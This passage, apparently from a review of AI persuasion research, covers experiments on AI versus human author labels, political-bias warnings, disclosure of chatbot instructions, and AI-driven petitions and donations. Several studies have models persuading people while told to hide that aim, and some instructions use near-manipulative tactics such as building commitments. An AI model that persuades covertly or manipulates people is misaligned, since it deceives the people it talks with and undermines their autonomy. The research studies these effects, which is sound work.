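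People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. This matters because people who argue back strengthen their own views. For example, someone who defends evening exercise by saying that it relieves stress, improves sleep and fits around work becomes more convinced of its benefits.

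In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or its position was effectively hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they see little point in arguing with a partner whose mind they can't change.

This explanation differs from the idea that people relax because AI has nothing to gain. A perceived motive is a belief about why the speaker is talking, while perceived persuadability is a belief about whether arguing back could change the speaker's mind. A telephone salesman reading from a script clearly wants something, but arguing with him won't change the script. A friend who doesn't care when you exercise has no motive to persuade you, but might still enjoy arguing about it and come round to your view.

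Tomaino and Jung tested their explanation in three ways. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued with it more, and the AI label's advantage shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. When participants got a one-way message that they couldn't answer, the AI label's advantage disappeared. The one-way message is the most informative test, because if people were simply less suspicious of an AI's motives, they should have found its message more persuasive even without a chance to reply. Telling people that an AI can be persuaded is less informative, because it may also make the AI seem more like a person with views to defend.

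Tomaino describes the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much of AI's advantage over real human persuaders they could explain.

### Conversations that worked under any label

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o try to talk 955 people out of either a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the AI or expert label nor instructions to write in a more human-like tone made a significant difference.

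An "expert" could be a person or an AI. In comments at the end, 45% of those assigned to the expert clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. If many never pictured a human, the label was less likely to make a difference. However, leaving out those who had detected the AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues also compared how well two statistical models accounted for the data, and the resulting Bayes factor favoured the model without the label or tone by more than 500,000 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence against a label effect, because the losing model also included several combinations of label, tone and type of belief, and a Bayes factor tends to penalise a model for every term that doesn't help. Judging from the precision of its other estimates, the study could probably detect a label effect of 3 or 4 points but could easily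 miss one of 1 or 2.

Participants also argued in much the same way under both labels. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their use of words that connect arguments or express certainty. This seems to conflict with Tomaino's finding that people argue less with AI. The results may differ because people think an expert is as hard to persuade as a machine, whereas Tomaino's participants believed their human partner was an equal.

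But in *Artificial Influence? Comparing AI and Human Persuasion in Reducing Belief Certainty*, conversations attributed to ChatGPT did not reduce people's certainty significantly more than those attributed to a peer. Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone in the treatment groups had up to five rounds of conversation with ChatGPT-4o, but some thought they were talking to ChatGPT, some to an expert, and some to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Across the three groups, 29% switched to the accurate belief. The supposed expert reduced certainty significantly more than the supposed fellow respondent did.

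That alone doesn't prove that the expert label beat the ChatGPT label, since one difference can be significant and another not even when the two are almost the same size. But if people trust AI because they think it is neutral and knowledgeable, the ChatGPT label should have worked best on those who thought so, and the researchers found no sign of this. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) concludes that the content of the messages may matter more than their apparent source.

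### Policy messages from an "expert AI model"

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested author labels on single messages. In 2024, they had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message, corrected for factual errors, on one of four little-discussed policies, such as geoengineering or letting colleges pay student athletes. They told readers that the author was an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or told them nothing about the author.

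The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points. Labeling them as AI-written made them 1.0 points less persuasive than attributing them to a human expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, so any advantage from the AI label was probably less than 1 point. Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.1 points.

Among readers given the AI label, 95% believed it, compared with 89% of those given the human label. Excluding readers who didn't believe their label increased the human label's lead to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. But excluding people after they have seen the label can make the groups less comparable, because people who doubt a human label may differ from those who doubt an AI one. Older readers did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

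Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had strong views, so readers had little reason to see the author as an opponent. A source that seemed neutral would therefore have had less of an advantage than in the studies on healthcare, vaccination and gun control. The word "expert" may also have made the two sources seem more alike.

### When the human seems more neutral

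Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected an AI label to help persuade people for three reasons. People may feel less pressure from a machine and so resist it less. They may lose less face by admitting a mistake to one. They may also assume that machines are objective, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the machine heuristic.

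The experiment had 554 participants from the US and UK who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds. Participants thought they were talking either to an AI or to a person described as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted with the model about their experiences with the fire department.

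Compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 points under the human label, so the human label was 5.9 points more persuasive (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). It made no difference which of the three people the participants thought they were talking to.

None of the three expected benefits of an AI label appeared. Participants saw the AI as more of a threat to their freedom and self-image than the supposed human, and as less neutral by about half a standard deviation. They also reported slightly more counterarguing with the AI, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

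Mediation analysis suggests that perceived neutrality accounted for much of the human label's lead. The human label raised ratings of the partner's neutrality by 0.68 on a 7-point scale, and each additional point of neutrality was associated with 5.65 points more belief change. Together, these estimates attribute about 3.9 points, or two-thirds of the lead, to perceived neutrality. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so some may have rated their partner as more neutral because they had changed their minds.

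The 5.9-point lead may also be too large. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people, almost a third of the group told that their partner was human, because they doubted it. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and the AI group had no such exclusion. If those 87 people had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, including them would reduce the lead to about 4 points. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, the lead would be about 1.4 points. The excluded and retained participants were similar in initial beliefs, age and education, but they may still have differed in how easy they were to persuade.

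The researchers also gave the supposed humans a backstory and delayed their replies to make them convincing. To keep the text comparable, a second copy of Claude rewrote the replies for both groups in a human-like tone, which made them less polite. People may have disliked this bluntness more in an AI because they didn't expect it, though Boissin and colleagues found no sign that a human-like tone had a different effect depending on the label.

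### What might explain the different results

This table compares the experiments on the points most likely to matter:

| Experiment | Format | Supposed human | Outcome | More effective label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Single message | Influencer or advocacy group | Receptiveness to an opposing view | AI |
| Tomaino | Conversation | Another participant | Change of opinion | AI |
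| Boissin and colleagues | Conversation | "Expert" | Belief in conspiracies and other unsupported ideas | No clear difference |
| Goel and colleagues | Conversation | Fellow respondent | Certainty in false beliefs | No clear difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Single message | Policy expert | Support for a policy | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Conversation | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Belief in a conspiracy | Human |

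The format doesn't explain the pattern, because single messages and conversations both appear among the experiments that favoured the AI label and among those that found no clear difference. Opposition to the participant's view can't explain it alone either. An AI label may help only when the message opposes that view, but the label didn't help in any of the three experiments on false beliefs and conspiracies, where the model also opposed participants.

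The outcome being measured probably matters more. The findings that favour AI concern willingness to listen and everyday opinions, such as when to exercise. On questions with a factual answer, the speaker may make less difference because the message contains evidence. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the null result doesn't mean the source never matters, only that it wasn't what limited persuasion in that setting.

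People don't always rate messages higher when they are attributed to AI. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated the same ChatGPT-written advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they thought ChatGPT had written it than when they thought another online worker had. Dolan (2026) reports in *People trust human nurses more than AI* that people found health advice more credible from a human nurse than from AI, although the advice itself often mattered more than its source. People who want advice may value a person's experience, while people who expect an argument may value a source that doesn't seem to belong to the other side. This would reconcile these findings with those of Lu and colleagues, but nobody has tested it by using the same labels for advice and opposing arguments in one experiment.

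Another likely reason for the differences is which human the AI was compared with. An AI seems neutral next to an advocacy group, but perhaps not next to a trainee social worker practising a difficult conversation. In both the vaccination study and the COVID-19 study, the source people saw as more neutral was more effective. Perceived motives may therefore matter even though AI doesn't always benefit from them. A good test would compare one AI with several humans, some with an obvious stake in the issue and some without, and measure both receptiveness and changes in opinion.

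Attitudes to AI may also have changed. Bard and PaLM 2 date from 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences and news coverage of manipulative chatbots have since made people warier of AI, particularly on health. If so, an AI label may now help a persuader less than it did in 2023. But the experiments also differ in topic, country and who the human was said to be, so they can't show a trend over time.

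For some misleading messages, the stated author seems to make little difference. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

### When nobody names the speaker

In experiments without labels, such as the debates in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than experts, only people's guesses about the speaker could have the same effect as a label. If that effect is equally strong for AI and human messages, its contribution to AI's lead is:

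contribution = *L* × (*p* − *q*)

*L* is how much more persuasive the same message is when people think it comes from an AI. *p* is the share of the AI's audience who think they are dealing with an AI, and *q* is the share of the human persuaders' audience who think so.

In the policy experiments by Bai and colleagues, about 94% of readers thought a human had written their message, whether the author was a human or an AI. This made *p* and *q* almost equal, so the speaker could contribute almost nothing, even if *L* was large.

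In the quiz, 91% of Claude's partners thought they had been talking to an AI, compared with 51% of those who had talked to a person. Because the difference is only 0.4, *L* would have to be 19 points to produce Claude's whole lead of 7.6 points. An effect that large is very unlikely, because people who thought their human partner was an AI were no more compliant than those who didn't.

Participants could most easily have guessed which messages came from an AI in the debates, because it wrote far more and far faster than any person could. But even if everyone recognised the AI and nobody mistook a debater for one, *L* would have to be 4.6 points to explain the AI's whole lead over the elite debaters. The upper end of Gallegos and colleagues' interval is a 0.8-point advantage for an AI label over a human one, and in the COVID-19 experiment the effect favoured the human label.

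*L* could still be larger for long messages full of facts, which none of these label experiments tested separately. Even then, the text would contribute to the effect. Without a label, people have to recognise an AI by how much it writes, how quickly it replies and how it phrases things, so making an AI pass for human would usually mean changing its messages too.

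## Warning people that the AI takes sides

An author label identifies the speaker but not the speaker's motives. People often assume that an AI has no side in an argument, so researchers can also test the speaker explanation by telling them that the AI takes a side.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested such a warning with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each held at least one economic belief that mainstream academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to change their minds over three rounds of conversation, using whatever arguments, tone and style would persuade best, but without inventing evidence.

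Participants knew they would be talking to ChatGPT. Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed them one of four screens:

- The first was a waiting screen with no information about bias.
- The second was a neutral note explaining that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that companies try to reduce bias.
- The third was a light warning that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of material that leaned towards the other party, and might be subtly biased as a result. Republicans read that this material came from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites. Democrats read that it came from cable news, X and conservative websites.
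- The fourth was a heavy warning, which added details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photo of him with a politician from the other party.

### A loss of 28%

Participants rated their agreement with the false belief from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal) before and after the conversation. Anyone who switched to the economists' view scored 0.

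| Screen | Average fall in belief | Persuasion lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | | |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% | 9 to 35% |
| Heavy warning | 0.86 | 28% | 16 to 40% |

The heavy warning reduced the fall in belief by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86. The other 72% remained even though people had just read that the AI leaned towards their political opponents.

The heavy warning may have reduced the AI's effect by somewhat more than 28%. Everyone in the experiment talked to a persuasive AI, so we can't tell how far ratings would have fallen without one. They probably would have fallen a little, because the researchers chose people who agreed with a false belief, and some of them will have given an unusually high rating the first time. If 0.20 points of the fall had nothing to do with persuasion, the AI's effect was 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 with the heavy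 one, a reduction of 34%.

The heavy warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who had agreed strongly with the false belief, 34.4% gave it up entirely without a warning and 22.1% did so after the heavy warning, a drop of more than a third. But this measure ignores partial changes. Someone who would have gone from 3 to 0 without a warning, but went from 3 to 1 with it, no longer counts as having given up the belief, although two-thirds of the change remains.

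The warnings made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. How much the warnings reduced persuasion did not differ significantly between the parties, between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less prior trust in AI.

### A biased source need not have a motive

In the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the neutral note made almost no difference, changing the final belief by 0.03 points. General warnings about AI also did little in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Participants read that AI can reproduce human biases and invent facts, then read a misleading AI-written article in favour of trickle-down economics. In both of the paper's experiments, the warning lowered their trust in AI but did not significantly reduce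 the article's influence. The researchers suggest that readers had become more sceptical but didn't know enough about economics to find the article's flaws.

So people may care more about whether an AI is against them than about whether it makes mistakes. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the neutral note was also reassuring.

It is also unclear whether the partisan warnings worked by making the AI seem to have a motive. The light warning was about the AI's training data, which could bias its answers without giving it a motive. Participants may have discounted what ChatGPT said as they would discount the readings of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The details about Altman in the heavy warning came closer to suggesting a motive, since they implied that someone with political loyalties was behind the AI. But the heavy warning reduced persuasion by only 0.07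 points more than the light one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Arguing more, not less

People could have resisted the supposedly biased AI by no longer paying attention, dismissing its evidence, or arguing with it. To find out which they did, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words each participant wrote and had GPT-5 mini compare 2,010 of the conversations in pairs. The model picked the more argumentative participant in each pair, and then did a separate round of comparisons for dismissiveness. In each round, it compared every conversation with about 60 others.

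A statistical model turned these judgements into a score for each person, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a measure of skill. In the basic version of the model, if two people have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that the judge picks the first as more argumentative is:

*e*<sup>*a*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*</sup>)

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if the first person's score is 1 higher. This method is useful because it is easier to say which of two people argues more than to rate either of them out of ten.

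People who saw the heavy warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of losing interest or becoming more dismissive, although the method measured dismissiveness less reliably. This fits the speaker explanation, but the analysis can't show that the arguing protected their beliefs. People who found the AI unconvincing for some other reason would also have had more to object to.

The extra arguing may also have changed what GPT-4.1 wrote. It had the same instructions in every group, but it replied to what people wrote, so someone who kept objecting would get different replies from someone who agreed. In 2023, MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reported an experiment in which researchers told 310 people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. People's expectations affected the tone of the chatbot's replies as well as their own.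 Some of the 28% could therefore come from worse replies. For example, GPT-4.1 may have spent its three rounds answering objections and never reached its best argument.

### How much of AI's lead this could explain

The experiment had no human persuaders, so the 28% isn't a share of AI's advantage over people. A human might lose just as much after a similar warning, since political hostility can apparently weaken messages that have nothing to do with AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention an experiment by Jin Woo Kim in which information about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, shifted opinion by 6 points in ordinary conditions, but by only 3 when the researchers had reinforced people's party loyalties and worded the information rudely.

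Apparent neutrality could explain AI's lead only if people saw the AI as much more neutral than its human competitor. In the debate experiments, AI moved opinions by 12.9 points, 4.6 more than the champion debaters did. A 28% reduction would have removed 3.6 points, most of that lead. But this assumes that participants thought as poorly of the debaters as the warned participants did of ChatGPT, and nobody had told them that the debaters belonged to the other side. Most people who want to change someone's mind, such as a colleague recommending a pension plan, don't look like political enemies. The ordinary suspicion that they have a motive probably reduces their persuasiveness less than the strong warning reduced ChatGPT's.

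### Showing people the AI's instructions

People who are warned that an AI is biased may still not know whether it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested disclosure of that aim. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to GPT-5.6-terra, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group got no information about the chatbot beforehand. A second group saw a prominent label identifying it as an AI. A third group saw the label and also read that the chatbot's goal was to make them support the policy, that it would use facts and expert opinions, and that it had instructions not to reveal its goal. They could read those instructions too.

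Opinions moved by 12.6 points without any disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by 6.3 when people also knew the chatbot's aim and instructions. The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without it, 98% said so afterwards.

The text can't easily explain the drop to 6.3 points. The chatbot didn't know what people had read, and it made about the same number of factual claims per message in each group, at least 95% of which were accurate. People in the third group also stayed in the conversation slightly longer. They reported more counterarguing, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups.

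This is the best evidence so far that an AI persuades better when its aim is hidden, but it is less clear that knowing the aim made people resist. People who weren't told the aim still tended to agree that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, averaging about 4.6 on a 7-point scale. Disclosure raised this by less than 0.6 points but halved the chatbot's effect on opinions. People may have reacted more strongly to learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, which is a reason to think it dishonest. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the disclosure's parts. A study could separate them by telling one group only that the chatbot is trying to change their minds.

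Some earlier results suggest that warnings matter less. When GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories, people who knew that it would try to persuade them changed their beliefs nearly as much as those who didn't. But that experiment was too small to rule out a much larger drop in persuasion.

Disclosure also did little in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot's effect on shoppers' choices by only about 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that shoppers had no opinion to defend. They could like a sponsored book without changing their minds about anything, whereas accepting an opposing campaign's argument means admitting that the other side has a point. Many shoppers also seem not to have connected the labels with the chatbot's advice, since even with disclosure they often failed to identify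 the books it had favoured.

### Disapproving of AI persuaders

If people find AI less threatening than a human with an agenda, they should mind less when a campaign uses AI to contact them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue that mattered to them, then imagine that a campaign on the opposing side had contacted them about it.

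The researchers randomly varied two parts of the description. The contact was either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and it either shared information and answered questions or used persuasion techniques to change the person's opinion. The table shows how much each change altered average ratings on 7-point scales:

| Rating | Persuasive rather than informational (US / UK) | AI rather than human (US / UK) |
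|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Good for public debate and learning | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Would avoid such campaigns | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willing to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

All the differences in the first five rows are statistically significant, but in the last row only −0.23 is. People therefore penalised campaigns both for trying to persuade and for using AI. In the US the two penalties added up. In the UK they partly overlapped, with AI making less difference to several ratings if the campaign was already trying to persuade. The researchers had expected the combination to draw a larger penalty than the two added together.

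These results don't support the idea that people feel freer with an AI persuader. People saw an AI as slightly more of a threat to their freedom than a human, although the persuasive aim mattered far more. Their main objection to AI seems to have been that campaigns shouldn't use it to persuade people.

But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured how acceptable people found a described encounter, not how far a real one would change their minds. People can disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and still find its arguments convincing. In the experiment that disclosed the chatbot's instructions, people thought worse of the campaign's methods, yet their opinions still moved by 6.3 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's description also stated the campaign's position and, in half the cases, its aim to persuade, so their study can't show how people respond to a chatbot when nobody has told them the campaign's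 position or aim.

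## Donations and petitions, where the aim is an action

Charities and campaigns want money, signatures and votes as well as agreement, but people who agree with a cause often do nothing for it. Most of the evidence that AI persuades by making many factual claims comes from opinion ratings, so this explanation may not hold for actions.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant got one of eight real petitions, such as one against facial recognition or one for protecting trees. In a conversation of about seven minutes, a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade them to sign it without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

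Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition by going to a separate website, giving a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 in the second, in March 2026. Neither experiment had human persuaders, and part of the increase may come simply from being asked, since the control group had not spent seven minutes being asked to sign.

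### Facts about the issue change opinions more than actions

The first experiment compared instructions to give facts with instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. Facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, and the random instructions raised it by 0.07. But signing rose by about 12 points with the facts and 13 with the random instructions.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. One was again to give facts about the issue. The others told the model to:

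- stir up empathy and moral outrage
- help the person plan when, where and how they would act
- describe the person as someone who acts on their values
- ask for small commitments that lead up to a pledge
- have the person imagine regretting that they did nothing
- give evidence of what one person's action achieves
- choose freely among all of these strategies

Free choice raised petition signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and small commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2 points, although they were among the best strategies for changing opinions. The other four strategies averaged about 19.

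The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures can't rule out a real link, since with only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The direct comparison of instructions is more convincing, because it is randomised and facts about the issue brought no extra signatures in either experiment.

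People's own reports are consistent with this. Opinions changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but petition signing did not increase (−0.15 and −0.16).

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues relate this to the distinction in political science between persuading people and mobilising them. Someone who already wants to protect trees may need a reason to sign today, but doesn't need more evidence that trees matter.

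So the number of claims can't be a general explanation of AI persuasion. It fits the results for opinions, but the least effective instruction for getting signatures was one that had greatly increased the number of claims in earlier experiments. Its effect was still 16.2 points, about four-fifths of the average, so facts aren't useless for getting people to act.

These results don't clearly favour manipulation either. Asking for small commitments comes close to it, because it uses people's wish to be consistent to get a pledge they might otherwise refuse. But planning did at least as well, and helping a willing person decide when to sign exploits no weakness. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, telling Gemini to use tactics such as fear and guilt brought almost no extra signatures.

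### Claude against professional fundraisers

To compare AI with people, Hackenburg and colleagues added a study of donations to their three studies of opinions. Participants chatted for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers' pay and prizes were the same as in the study of opinions.

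Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, one of the strategies from the petition experiments. A persuader using this strategy talks more about what a pound can buy for a child than about how many children are in need.

Claude raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21.3 percentage points, or 21.3p, compared with a control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Claude's lead was 14.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio between the two effects is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been as small as 1.5 points or as large as 11.6.

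Most of the lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, so even if all these extra donors had given the full £1, they would account for only 6 of the 14.7 points. A pitch about what each sum achieves could well lead to larger gifts, since it gives people a reason to donate more.

Claude's lead was also relatively larger than it had been for opinions. Canvassers from the same firm had achieved just over half of AI's effect on opinions, but achieved less than a third of it on donations. The request for money can't explain the difference between Claude and the canvassers, because both sought donations. But the study didn't test a version of Claude that wrote at human length and speed, so it is unclear whether Claude again owed its lead to producing more text.

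### Why the ratings don't reveal what worked

Persuadees also rated their partner on seven mechanisms that might lead people to give, which correspond to the first seven strategies in the petition experiments. They rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven, but that does not mean all seven contributed.

Claude had instructions to use only one of these strategies, giving facts about what a donation achieves, and it led on that rating by 10.3 points out of 100. It led by more on helping people make a concrete plan (15.0 points) and on building up commitments (12.6). Claude may have done these things without instructions. But people who have just had a convincing conversation may rate their partner highly on everything, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Persuadees also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which fits that explanation.

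When all the ratings rise together, researchers can't tell which of them affected donations. To find out, they would have to assign Claude different strategies at random and compare the donations.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave persuadees another £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect, and the difference between them was 1.4 points (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0). This matters less to a charity, which keeps the first donation, than to a political campaign, which may need people to stay persuaded until election day.

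### A long, factual conversation without a persuasive aim

If AI raises donations just by writing more and giving more facts, it should do so even when nobody has told it to persuade. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides a test. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Both kinds of adviser were told to give advice, but neither was told to argue for a donation.

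ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 64.5. ChatGPT also shared facts about the charity more often, and participants found its advice more convincing and trusted it more. Yet they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few pounds, but it should have detected a lead as large as Claude's over the canvassers, which would have been about £14.

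The recommendations help explain why. When advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT recommended £36.70 on average and human advisers £35.90. When the same model was asked directly what to do with the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming their plans in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for human advisers.

In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 changed beliefs just as much when it was told only to inform people. Evidence against a conspiracy theory supports a conclusion without further argument, but people can't work out how much of a prize to keep from facts about malaria alone, so an adviser has to argue for an amount.

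An AI arguing for a charity can use facts to redirect donations to it. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A conversation with an AI that argued for the foundation raised donations to it by 45.9% compared with a control conversation, and a single AI message raised them by 28.7%. However, evidence may influence a choice between two charities more easily than a choice between donating money and keeping it.

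Having an aim therefore seems to matter more for donations than for beliefs about conspiracies. But it can't explain Claude's lead over the canvassers, who had the same aim and also had money at stake.

### Appeals of about 36 words

AI can also raise slightly more money than people when it has almost no room for facts. In the two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, 658 and then 642 Americans each read six social media posts for cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by people. No post could exceed 280 characters. Readers didn't know who had written the posts, and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the six charities and themselves.

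The human writers in the first experiment were 16 students with training in behavioural science. In the second they were 164 members of the public, who competed for $10 bonuses.

| | AI posts | Human posts |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness out of 7, first experiment | 5.09 | 4.84 |
| Persuasiveness out of 7, second experiment | 4.81 | 4.46 |
| Share of bonus per post, first experiment | 14.2% | 12.7% |
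| Share of bonus per post, second experiment | 13.3% | 10.5% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but those in donations were less than a third of a cent per post. The posts appeared together and competed for the same 10 cents, so the experiments show which posts people preferred to reward, but not that AI posts would increase the total donated.

Length can't explain the result, at least in the first experiment, where the AI posts averaged 36 words and the human ones 38.7. Readability formulas can't explain it either, since the AI posts used longer words and scored as harder to read. Speed played no part because nobody had to wait for a reply. The remaining explanations are the wording and the choice of appeal, which the experiments did not vary separately.

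Such small differences may not matter much in practice. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* analysed 1.5 million petitions from a site that gave its users an AI writing tool. After the site introduced the tool, petitions changed in wording and became more alike, but they were no more successful. People wrote these petitions with AI's help, so the study does not directly compare AI and human persuaders. A petition's success also depends on how many people see it.

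### Posts written for the wrong reader

Some of the charity posts were written for readers of a particular age, sex, political leaning and religiosity. The researchers deliberately showed each participant some posts meant for someone very different. For example, a religious, right-leaning man over 55 would see posts written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

This false personalisation made AI posts less persuasive. In the second experiment, readers rated falsely personalised AI posts 4.55, compared with 4.94 for general AI posts and 4.93 for correctly personalised ones. Human posts received much the same ratings whoever they were for.

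The donations don't show the same pattern. False personalisation reduced them in the first experiment, but in the second, wrongly personalised posts received 11.0% of the bonus, general posts 11.1% and correctly personalised posts 13.7%. The paper suggests that false personalisation harmed donations to AI posts in particular, but its statistical tests found no difference in this effect between AI and human posts.

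Readers may have given the mismatched posts lower ratings because they noticed the tactic. An appeal to faith looks like a sales technique to a reader who has none, and people who recognise a technique may resist it, as the speaker explanation predicts. But correctly personalised posts used the same technique and weren't rated lower, perhaps because an appeal that fits the reader is harder to notice. A simpler possibility is that readers found the mismatched posts irrelevant or disliked the values in them.

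Human posts may have avoided the penalty because their writers tailored them less strongly, which would also explain why correct personalisation did little to raise their ratings. The researchers didn't ask readers whether they had noticed any tailoring, so this explanation is untested. A future experiment could partly test it by including a wrong detail unrelated to the reader's values, such as the name of another town. If that also lowered ratings, visible tailoring would be a more likely cause of the penalty than a clash of values. In political conversations, correct personal information had added less than half a point.

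### Telling donors that AI was involved

In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that fundraising letters by AI and letters by people raised donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when readers learned that AI had been involved, even if it had only edited the letter. If people gave more to an AI because it seems to have no motive, telling them about the AI should have helped. Donors may take the use of AI as a sign that the charity made little effort, whatever they think of the AI's motives.

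The effect of a label can also depend on the text. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes experiments by Talhelm and colleagues in which a human fundraiser received 74.7 out of 100 tokens with a third-person story and 50.2 with a first-person one. For an AI fundraiser, the first-person story worked better. A label experiment that used only one kind of story could therefore misrepresent how donors respond to AI.
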